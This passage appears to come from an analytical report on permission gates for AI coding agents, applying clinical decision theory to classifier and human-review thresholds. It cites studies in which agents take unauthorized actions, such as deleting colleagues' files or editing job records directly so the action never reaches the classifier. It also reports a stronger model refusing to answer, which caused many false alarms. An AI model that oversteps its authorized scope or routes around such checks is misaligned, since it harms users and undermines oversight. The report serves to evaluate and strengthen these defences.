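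| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error when told to look for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Asking the reviewing agent to find bugs, rather than to check that the patch was correct, improved calibration for all three models. For example, one patch added a missing search field but failed. An ordinary reviewer had been 85% confident that the patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that other code would still leave the field out, and was only 25% confident.

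For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug-finding prompt lowered forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad patches. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to match past results worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01. The prompt lowered the other two models' forecasts more for bad patches, which suggests that the search provided some information about patch quality, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

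The rescaled forecasts are little help in choosing which patches to check, because GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary forecasts ranked patches barely better than a coin toss (an AUC of 0.58, against 0.5 for chance) and rescaling does not change the ranking. A forecaster who gives every patch a 35% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if 35% succeed, but those forecasts don't distinguish good patches from bad ones. A gate needs scores that are calibrated and that differ between safe and dangerous actions.

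Loss of confidence during a task was not a good warning sign either. On 97% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked, but its confidence fell about as much on tasks where it succeeded as on tasks where it failed.

Tools can raise or lower a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong with and without tools. After the model was trained to use web search, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions. After it was trained to run code, its average confidence fell from 97% to 89% on a set of math problems. They suggest that search results are noisy but reassuring, while running code exposes the model's mistakes. A team that gives its agent a new tool should therefore recheck the agent's calibration.

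### Which uncertainty measure to use

In August 2026, two studies compared ways to measure an agent's uncertainty over many steps. One of them, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard, 2026), tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. Running a task several times and measuring how well the runs agreed was often best. Among methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess its own run was best in most settings. Results from token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favored each word it produced, depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps.

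Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for self-assessment in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

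A gate can apply the repetition method by asking the agent several times what it would do next, without carrying out any of the proposals. Disagreement among the proposals is a good reason to escalate, but agreement doesn't show that an action is safe. For example, the proposals will all agree if the agent always reads "clean up old branches" as an instruction to delete the server copies.

Separate safety classifiers don't rely on the agent's self-assessment, but their probabilities can also be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared models that detect unsafe content and found that two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable probabilities than the paper's own model. Even that model had an average calibration error of 0.0875, or almost 9 percentage points.

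A small average error can also be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a classifier gives every action a 0.1% risk of harm when 2% are harmful. Its calibration error is only 0.019, but at a threshold of 1%, the gate allows every action. Asking about every action would be better by the equivalent of about ten catches per 1,000 actions.

### Recalibration on logged outcomes

Recalibration corrects a score using actions whose outcomes are known. The most common method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers, a and b:

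log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the original score

Changing *a* raises or lowers every risk, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or pulls them together. Machine learning researchers use much the same method under the name Platt scaling. Isotonic regression, which Zhang and colleagues offer as an option for their gate, can fit any rising curve but is more likely to fit noise when data are scarce.

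If scores are a tenth of their correct values, setting a to 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and b to 1 turns 0.2% back into 2%. It turns 4% into 29% instead of the correct 40%, but this doesn't matter at a threshold of 1%, because the gate escalates the action either way. More generally, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that, among all corrections that keep the ranking the same, a score has the highest net benefit only if it is calibrated at the threshold.

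They therefore propose giving more weight to cases near the threshold when fitting a and b. They tried this on a heart disease score with a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Among 538 Black men, the score predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% developed the disease. After a correction for fitting and testing on the same data, ordinary recalibration achieved 17% of the maximum net benefit and the weighted version achieved 30%. The confidence intervals were very wide and overlapped heavily.

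At a gate, the team would record each action's score, have people label a random sample of actions as harmful or harmless, fit a and b on older sessions, and test the result on newer ones. All the actions from one session should go into either the fitting set or the test set, because they often share a cause and so aren't independent. Van Calster and colleagues warn that calibration drifts as patients and practices change, and it is likely to drift when a company updates its agent too.

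Classifiers for rare harms overestimate the probability of harm if their developers train them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of balancing on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, of which 20% were malignant. Balancing did not improve the AUC, which stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but it inflated the predicted risks so much that net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% or higher.

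Developers can often correct the inflation easily. If they draw the examples at random within each group, the true odds are the score's odds multiplied by the odds of harm at the gate. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 50% means a risk of 0.1%, and a score of 90% means 0.9%. The 0.5% threshold for branch deletions corresponds to a raw score of about 83%.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* shows such a correction for a rare complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. Its model, trained on data with extra copies or synthetic examples of the rare cases, predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. Changing only *a* brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases to 1.00, but the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00, so the true risk could be anywhere from half to twice the corrected figure.

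Recalibration can also use more than one score. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from an agent's token probabilities over a whole run and fitted a simple logistic model to past successes and failures. On a very hard set of exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031. The AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from correcting the general level of confidence. On another set of questions, the method worked with only 100 to 400 examples. However, Matsnev points out that most commercial services do not provide token probabilities, which this method needs.

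*CORA* sets a cut-off without estimating the probability of harm. The cut-off keeps the share of steps that are both harmful and carried out below a set limit. This works even if the scores are on an arbitrary scale, provided future actions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. But the limit doesn't restrict false alarms, so the team still needs a harm ratio to decide whether the limit is worth the reviews it requires.

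### When yes or no is enough

A gate can sometimes work without a probability for each action. If a classifier answers only yes or no, the risk for each answer is the share of actions with that answer that are harmful. In the earlier example with Anthropic's classifier, 17% of the actions that the full pipeline flags are harmful, compared with 0.017% of those it allows. The team can follow the classifier for any class of action with a threshold between these two figures, such as branch deletions, which have a threshold of 0.5%.

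If the gate records each stage's result, it can also treat the actions that the second stage releases as a separate group, and escalate them only in classes whose threshold is below their 0.13% risk of harm.

These shares depend on the base rate, as do the switching points between policies, so the team should recompute them when the agent changes. A yes/no answer also cannot separate actions that a person should review from those so risky that the gate should block them. The team needs a finer score or another stage to make that distinction.

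### Few data near a low threshold

When the threshold is low, probabilities need to be most accurate in the range where harmful examples are scarcest. Suppose a team labels 1,000 branch deletions with scores close to 0.5% and finds five harmful ones. The observed rate matches the scores, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. These limits correspond to harm ratios of about 610 and 85, so the team can't tell whether its gate applies the ratio of 199 that it chose.

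Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 200,000 labeled actions to include 200 harmful ones. Anthropic used 52 real cases to estimate its classifier's miss rate. Even 200 harmful actions might not be enough for a low threshold, because a good classifier gives most of them high scores, so few fall near the cut-off.

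Small test sets can make very different cut-offs look equivalent. *NEXUS* used Platt scaling to reduce its calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but it had only 428 synthetic cases, about 64 of them for testing. On the test cases, a pair of cut-offs at 30% and 10% had the same F1 as a pair at 75% and 70%.

Better statistical methods help only if there are enough data. In one of Mishra and colleagues' simulations, with a 30% threshold, weighted recalibration on 5,000 cases achieved 50% of the maximum net benefit, compared with 46% for the ordinary method. With 500 cases, both achieved 45%. Harmful examples would be much rarer near a 0.5% threshold.

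For a customer database with a threshold of 1 in 40,000, the team would need about 40,000 labeled deletions near the threshold to expect one harmful case. Collecting them would take almost 110 years at one deletion a day, so a score cannot replace the rule of sending every such deletion to a person.

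## Measuring a gate when incidents are rare

A gate that outputs only yes or no doesn't need calibrated scores, but a team still needs to know the gate's error rates. Clinical validation studies often include hundreds of people who develop the disease, while Anthropic's main miss rate comes from 52 real actions.

### Nine misses in 52

A miss rate of 17% means about 9 misses in 52. If the 52 were a random sample of harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The nearest count is 3, which would mean that the filter caught the other 6 of the 9 missed actions and the second stage released them.

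The next table shows how far chance alone could move the switching points between policies. It uses a base rate of one in 1,000 and the published false positive rates.

| Move | Count out of 52 | 95% interval | Worthwhile above a harm ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything → full pipeline | 43 caught by the pipeline | 70–91% | 4.4 to 5.7 |
| Full pipeline → fast filter alone | 6 caught by the filter, then released | 5–23% | 350 to 1,500 |
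| Fast filter alone → ask about everything | 3 missed by the filter | 2–16% | 5,800 to 46,000 |

For the branch deletions, the full pipeline remains the best policy at harm ratios from 50 to 300, wherever the true rates fall within these intervals. A team with a harm ratio of 1,000 can't tell from 52 cases whether to keep the second stage.

The false positive rate is uncertain too. A rate of 0.4% in 10,000 calls is about 40 false alarms, with an interval from 0.29% to 0.54%. Across that interval, the first switching point ranges from 3.5 to 6.5, which is a wider range than the uncertainty in the miss rate produces.

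These intervals account only for sampling error. The 52 actions include only those somebody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, so it will probably miss a larger share of new actions.

A classifier may give different answers for the same action. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of Claude Code's classifier on the same 24 harmful actions. The classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but it can't replace testing more actions.

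A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence. When a gate stops all n harmful actions in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. For 52 actions, that is about 6%.

### Why the base rate must come from live traffic

The switching points also depend on the base rate. We can't estimate it from the 52 actions, because Anthropic collected them for being harmful, or from benchmarks, because their designers choose the tasks. *SNARE* (2026) searches for ordinary requests that lead coding agents to take unauthorized actions. About 19.5% of its tasks led to such actions, ranging from 4.8% to 57.2% across pairings of agent and model. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included unauthorized changes.

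Small changes in wording can change these rates a lot. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do. Without that statement, it overstepped 17.1% of the time.

Suppose a team with a harm ratio of 199 used 19.5% as its base rate. With Anthropic's error rates, reviewing every action would be best at any harm ratio above 57, so the team would do that. If the true base rate were one in 1,000, the full pipeline would be far better.

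The team therefore needs a random sample of the actions that reach its own gate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and had Claude classify them. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible. People want most irreversible actions, such as an email to a customer, so this figure isn't a base rate of harm. The researchers also couldn't inspect the underlying data, for privacy reasons, or tell whether some actions were simulated.

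Labeling errors matter a lot when harm is rare. If a model wrongly labels 1% of harmless actions as harmful, a true base rate of 0.1% will look like about 1.1%. A person should check every action the model labels harmful and some of the rest.

Even with perfect labels, 10,000 actions at a base rate of one in 1,000 would include only about ten harmful ones. The interval for the base rate would run from 0.05% to 0.18%. That uncertainty alone would put the switching point between the full pipeline and the fast filter anywhere from about 420 to 1,430.

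### Reweighting a test set with extra harmful cases

Random samples waste most of the labeling effort on harmless actions. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases, and one solution is a nested case-control study. They start with a listed population and take everyone who developed the disease (the cases) and a sample of the people who didn't (the controls). They then weight each person by 1 divided by that person's probability of being sampled.

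*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* tests this on a breast cancer model. Of 4,377 women, 163 developed cancer within ten years. The researchers drew 163 controls, so each control represented about 26 women on average. They repeated the draw 100 times.

In the full population, 1.69 times as many cancers occurred as the model predicted. This ratio was 18.38 in the unweighted samples and 1.68 in the weighted ones. The unweighted decision curve also wrongly suggested that the model was no better than screening everyone.

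The same mistake can happen at a gate. Suppose a log holds 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A team tests its gate on all 100 and on a random 900 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The gate catches 83 harmful actions and raises 9 false alarms. Each harmless action in the test stands for 111 in the log, so the 9 false alarms count as 999. At a harm ratio of 199, the net benefits are:

| | Gate | Ask about everything |
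|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, in catches per 1,000 test actions | 83 − 9/199 = 83.0 | 100 − 900/199 = **95.5** |
| Weighted, in catches per 100,000 logged actions | 83 − 999/199 = **78.0** | 100 − 99,900/199 = −402 |

Without the weights, the team would conclude that it should review everything.

If the team had tested only half of the harmful actions, each tested one would count twice. If it had deliberately picked more deletions than other commands, it would need a separate weight for each group. In the breast cancer study, matching controls to cases by risk made the unweighted results worse, but weighting still corrected them.

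Weighting also magnifies noise. With 9 false alarms in 900, the interval for the weighted total runs from about 530 to 1,900. The method works only when every test action is drawn from a log with a known probability of selection. Invented attacks have no such probability, so weighting can't turn results from a synthetic benchmark into an estimate for live traffic.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The log is missing some outcomes. A blocked action never runs, so no one can observe whether it would have done damage. A team can still label it as harmful or harmless by asking the responsible people whether they wanted it, but can only guess the size of the loss. An allowed action usually gets a label only if someone notices that it went wrong.

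Medical researchers use the term verification bias for a similar problem, in which patients who test negative rarely have the biopsy that would reveal a missed cancer. The less carefully a team looks for a gate's misses, the higher the sensitivity it will report. If a gate stops 83 of 100 harmful actions and staff notice only 5 of the 17 misses, the team will count 83 catches out of 88 harmful actions and calculate a sensitivity of 94% instead of 83%.

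The direct remedy is to audit allowed actions at random. In the example with Anthropic's full pipeline, only about one allowed action in 5,900 is harmful, so 10,000 audits would find one or two harmful actions. The team can find more by concentrating on actions that the fast filter flagged and the second stage released, of which one in 780 is harmful. If it audits 8,000 of these and 2,000 that the filter did not flag, it should find about ten harmful actions.

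The team must then weight the two groups differently. Per million actions, each audited action in the second group represents 457 actions, so finding a single harmful one there would suggest 457 misses when the true number is 66. The concentrated audit therefore gives a good estimate of how many harmful actions the second stage lets through, but a poor estimate of how many the filter misses.

The team can have people judge a random sample of blocked actions, or run the blocked commands on a disposable copy of the system to see what they would have done. It can also test a new classifier on old actions without carrying any of them out, as Yang and colleagues did. All of these methods depend on complete logs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where the verdict won't reflect an action that the logging doesn't capture.

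Later incident review can find harm that nobody reported at the time. AI News reports that OpenAI's internal monitor of coding agents did better than employee reports. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of agent runs in roughly five months, though many came from deliberate tests.

Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The review excluded unflagged sessions, so these figures aren't base rates. The comparison could also mislead if the two groups of users did different work, or if the safety systems flagged one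 kind of session more readily.

### The benchmark of ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the stress test of auto mode that BestHub described secondhand. Its 128 prompts asked an agent to delete branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The prompts varied in how vague they were, how many targets they covered and how risky the setting was. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

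| | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier saw | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 that never reached it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Actions from the same prompt tend to go wrong together, so the researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts instead of individual actions.

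The 36.8% of actions that never reached the classifier were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows automatically. In the benchmark, this folder held the records of jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record directly.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary sessions, while the benchmark puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and leaves the boundary between them vague.

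The two tests also differ in how much information a classifier had about the rules. Ji and colleagues say their labels mechanically apply each prompt's limits. But when Yang and colleagues reran the prompts on three products in November 2026, they found that 132 of 143 harmful actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. For example, one prompt asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Deleting a colleague's files is still a real harm, but a classifier could not reliably detect the violation without being given the rule.

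| Product | Missed in the live rerun | Missed on a repeat of the same actions | Missed with the rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Stating the rules also cut false alarms, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the agents redid all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Adding one sentence to state the rules therefore changed the base rate, the miss rate and the false positive rate.

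Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, helped less. It appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Teams often recompute results for a new base rate but keep the same sensitivity and false positive rate. The benchmark results show that this can cause large errors. If 10% of a team's harmful actions resemble those in the benchmark and the rest resemble Anthropic's, the overall miss rate is about 24%, and it rises to 49% if half resemble those in the benchmark.

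In the benchmark, auto mode stopped 5 of 22 unwanted branch deletions and 2 of 10 permitted ones. With those rates, a harm ratio of 199 and a base rate of one in 1,000, its net benefit is −777 catches per million actions, compared with +810 using Anthropic's rates. These counts are small enough that the estimates are rough, but with rates like these the choice is essentially between the default policies of asking about every vague request and asking about none. The team should ask about all of them if more than about one in 200 leads to an unwanted deletion.

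### Deciding before the data are good

Statisticians have proposed several ways to calculate confidence intervals for net benefit. Vickers and colleagues object to using these intervals to decide whether to adopt a model. They argue that a doctor has to do something with the next patient, so the doctor should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, however small or uncertain its advantage. Uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more data.

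A hypothetical prostate cancer model illustrates this. It was tested on 600 men, 25% of whom have high-grade cancer. At a 10% threshold, the model has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men. It narrowly misses conventional statistical significance, and a study would need to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of reaching it. At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 men would be too few. Requiring significance before using the model would therefore mean continuing needless biopsies.

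Kerr and colleagues disagree, arguing that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty and that intervals matter most when the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers and colleagues prefer to report the probability that each option is best, or the value of further information.

The value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. Suppose the second stage releases some harmful actions that the fast filter caught, and a team thinks these are equally likely to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of harmful actions. One in 1,000 actions is harmful, and dropping the second stage adds 80,919 false alarms per million actions.

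At a harm ratio of 800, these false alarms cancel out the benefit of 101 catches. The filter alone gains 50, 100 or 200 catches depending on the true share, so after subtracting 101, it leads the full pipeline by about 16 catches on average. The team should therefore use the filter alone for now. If the team knew the true share, it would use the filter alone only when the share was 20%, and the average lead would rise to 33. Perfect information is worth the difference, about 17 catches per million actions. If a false alarm costs $2, the team should spend at most about $28,000 on labeling for every million actions it expects.

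At a harm ratio of 199, the extra false alarms offset the benefit of 407 catches. The full pipeline is the better choice in all three cases, so a more precise estimate of this share would not change the decision.

The argument is harder to support when severe events are few. For example, a type of database change might have the same costs as deleting a customer database, and so the same threshold of 1 in 40,000. If the team has records of 20,000 such changes and none was harmful, the observed rate of harm is zero, which favors allowing all such changes. But the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 1 in 6,700, six times the threshold.

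The observed rate is a poor estimate because few people would bet that the true risk is exactly zero. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary harmful case and one harmless case, which gives a risk of 1 in 20,002. At that risk, the team should ask every time. The Jeffreys rule adds half a case of each kind and gives 1 in 40,002, almost exactly the threshold. These two standard methods disagree because the data contain so little information about the risk. After one real incident, both would favor asking.

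Vickers and colleagues' principle still holds here, since the team does best by choosing the option with the highest expected benefit. A wide interval alone isn't a reason for caution, because expected loss depends only on the average risk. With 150 cancers among 600 men, the net benefit computed from the observed counts is nearly the same as the expected benefit, but the two may be far apart when there are few events.

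Severe events also distort the harm ratio. Of the ten unwanted branch deletions used earlier to estimate the average loss, one cost $4,000. Without it, the average falls from $500 to $111 and the harm ratio from 199 to about 43. If one unwanted deletion in ten is that costly, about 35% of teams with ten recorded incidents will not have seen a severe one. When the base rate is one in 1,000, the full pipeline is best at both ratios, so missing the severe event would not change the choice here.

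Deciding now and learning more are also harder to separate at a gate than in the prostate example. If the team allows every database change, it learns about a harmful one only when someone notices. If it asks about every change, it learns whether each one is harmful, provided the reviewers judge correctly. Another 20,000 reviews at $2 each would cost $40,000. If reviewers found nothing harmful, even the risk estimate from Laplace's rule would fall just below the threshold, and the team could stop asking.

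## Human review as an imperfect and tiring test

Asking reviewers about another 20,000 database changes helps a team only if they judge the changes correctly. Reviewers approve some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones, and they miss more harmful ones after a long run of prompts. Escalating an action therefore adds a second test with its own sensitivity, specificity and burden, and for some actions that test isn't worth doing.

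### Deriving the review zone

Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a test is worth doing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They called the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold. A textbook chapter, UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), derives both by comparing the expected costs of three choices. At a gate, the choices are to allow, refuse or review an action that is harmful with probability p. The other quantities are:

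- L, the loss if a harmful action runs
- b, the cost of refusing a harmless action
- r, the cost of a review
- Se, the reviewer's sensitivity
- Sp, the reviewer's specificity (the share of harmless actions the reviewer approves)

The expected costs are:

allow = p × L

refuse = (1 − p) × b

review = r + p × (1 − Se) × L + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × b

At the lower limit, allowing and reviewing cost the same. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

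p × Se × L = r + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × b

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the price of the review plus the harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. Solving for p gives

lower limit = [(1 − Sp) × b + r] / [Se × L + (1 − Sp) × b]

At the upper limit, refusing and reviewing cost the same:

(1 − p) × Sp × b = r + p × (1 − Se) × L

Here the left side is the value of the harmless actions that a review saves from refusal, and the right side is the price of the review plus the harmful actions that slip past the reviewer. Solving for p gives

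upper limit = [Sp × b − r] / [Sp × b + (1 − Se) × L]

If the reviewer never stops a harmless action, the lower limit is r / (Se × L), the same as the earlier threshold for a review that prevents only part of the loss.

UCSF illustrates the limits with a rapid flu test. Treating a patient who has flu is worth $100, and treating one who doesn't wastes $60, so without a test a doctor should treat when the risk of flu is above 37.5%. The test costs $10, has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and is worth doing when the risk is between 17% and 57%. That range would widen to 4% to 70% if the test were free, or to 10% to 83% if it were perfect but still cost $10.

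The chapter also suggests asking whether you would do a test if it were perfect, and whether you would do it if it were free. Doctors don't perform spinal taps on feverish babies who look well, because the procedure is too unpleasant and risky for such a small chance of finding anything. They don't screen 30-year-old women with mammograms, because false positives would far outnumber the few real cancers even if the test were free.

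Calculations of when to test can easily leave out the test's own harms and costs. de Rooij and colleagues report limits of 0.92% and 77% for testing unstable outpatients with HIV for tuberculosis. Their calculation treats the test as free, and they warn that a costly test may not be worth doing just above the lower limit. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) consider a man who may have prostate cancer, at first counting only deaths. Surgery saves up to 10% of men with the disease and kills 0.4%, while a biopsy kills 0.09%. They give limits of 0% and 21% for biopsy, which fit the formula only if the biopsy is harmless. Including its risk of death gives 1.3% and 16%. At a gate, r should also include the reviewer's reading time and lost concentration, and the agent's wait.

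### How the zone shrinks

Suppose a harmful action costs 1,000 times as much as a review, and refusing a harmless one costs ten times as much as a review. Then L = 1,000, b = 10 and r = 1. The reviewer approves 97% of harmless actions. With a sensitivity of 89%, the limits are:

lower limit = (0.3 + 1) / (890 + 0.3) = 0.15%

upper limit = (9.7 − 1) / (9.7 + 110) = 7.3%

The next table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. All the sensitivities except the perfect reviewer's come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

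| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Review is best at risks between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with no false rejections | 100% | 0.1% and 90% |
| As good as auto mode's classifier | 89% | 0.15% and 7.3% |
| Human tester early in a session | 17% | 0.76% and 1.04% |
| Average human tester | 13.6% | 0.95% and 1.0% |
| Human tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | no risk |

In the last row, the formula gives a lower limit of 2.6% and an upper limit of 0.9%, so the zone is empty. Without a reviewer, the gate should switch from allowing to refusing at a risk of 10/1,010, or 0.99%. A poor reviewer is useful only near that point, where allowing and refusing are almost equally bad.

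The highest risk at which an action should go to human review falls sharply when the reviewer misses some harmful actions. The limit is 90% for a perfect reviewer but 7.3% for one who catches 89% of harmful actions, because each harmful action that gets through is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. Above the limit, the gate does better to refuse the action outright.

The zone exists only if

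Se + Sp − 1 > r/b + r/L

The left side is the reviewer's Youden index. In the example it must exceed 0.101, so a reviewer with a specificity of 97% needs a sensitivity above 13.1%. The average tester barely meets the requirement, and at the most favorable risk their review saves 0.05 units, compared with 7.5 for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 89%.

The loss from a needless refusal matters as much as the loss from a harmful action. If b is 200 instead of 10, because the refused work is urgent and the agent has no other way to do it, the average tester's zone runs from 4.9% to 18%. Even a tester who catches 5% has a zone, from 12.5% to 16.9%. Weak human review is therefore most useful when both mistakes cause large losses, and least useful when the agent can easily replace the action with something safer.

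### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

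The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode's classifier. They stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Given sampling error, the testers' average sensitivity could be anywhere from 11.6% to 15.8%. That range includes 13.1%, the lowest sensitivity at which review is worthwhile in the example. Even with more than a thousand people, the study can't show whether the average tester has a review zone at those costs.

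A reviewer this weak raises the threshold in the branch example from 0.5% to 2.9%. The original calculation assumed that a $2 review averts 80% of a $500 loss, but a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful deletions averts only $68 on average. The harm ratio falls from 199 to 33 because a review prevents less of the harm, even though a lost branch is as bad as before.

The study could have made people look worse at review than they are. The testers had no stake in the code and little reason to know which files mattered, while someone guarding their own company's production server has more to lose and more context. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were chosen to be plainly dangerous, whereas real harmful actions are often subtler.

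The planted commands probably also made the classifier look better than it is, because a dangerous command unrelated to the user's task is easy to recognize as unwanted. The classifier's miss rate was 17% in real sessions, where the right decision usually depends on what the user agreed to.

The drop from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue alone. The announcement does not say whether Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, testers who reached their fiftieth prompt quickly may have approved everything from the start.

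Anthropic is also comparing its own product with the alternative, in an announcement that makes the product the default. The scores don't account for false positives by the testers or the classifier, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the net benefit of the testers or the classifier can't be calculated without their false positive rates.

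The table's specificity of 97% therefore comes from ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Since nearly all prompts are presumably harmless, this is a rough estimate of the share of harmless actions they approve. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all prompts.

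Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when the question is about the direction of the work. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well they detect harm.

Anthropic compared flagged real sessions and found serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those approved by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This matches the direction of the experiment's result. The users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they also chose their own permission mode.

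### Escalating what a classifier has flagged

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
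| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a gate sent every command the classifier flags to these testers for a decision, it would stop 137 dangerous commands, or 13%, compared with 937 if it refused all flagged commands automatically. Letting the testers approve flagged commands would therefore undo most of the protection. The real loss could be smaller, because a prompt that carries a warning from the classifier might get more attention than the ordinary prompts in the study.

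People also do not make up for the classifier's misses. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands are apparently hard for both, so multiplying the two miss rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

The review zone leads to a similar conclusion for ordinary traffic. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17% of the actions flagged by Anthropic's full pipeline are harmful. With L = 1,000 and b = 10, that risk is above the upper limit even for a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions, so the gate should refuse these actions. The actions that the fast filter flags and the second stage releases have a risk of 0.13%, just below the lower limit, so the gate should allow them. With these values, none of the groups should go to a human reviewer, and refusing flagged actions,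 as auto mode usually does, is the right response.

If the loss from refusing a harmless action is instead 200, the flagged group falls inside the zone even for the average tester, so a person should review it.

The second test can also be another model. If a human review costs $2 and a classifier call costs one cent, r for the classifier is 0.005. With a sensitivity of 89% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier's zone runs from about 0.005% to 8.3%. These limits are approximate because the two rates come from different sets of actions, but the classifier is clearly cheap enough to be worth using at risks far too small to justify interrupting someone.

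### Better prompts and more frequent harm

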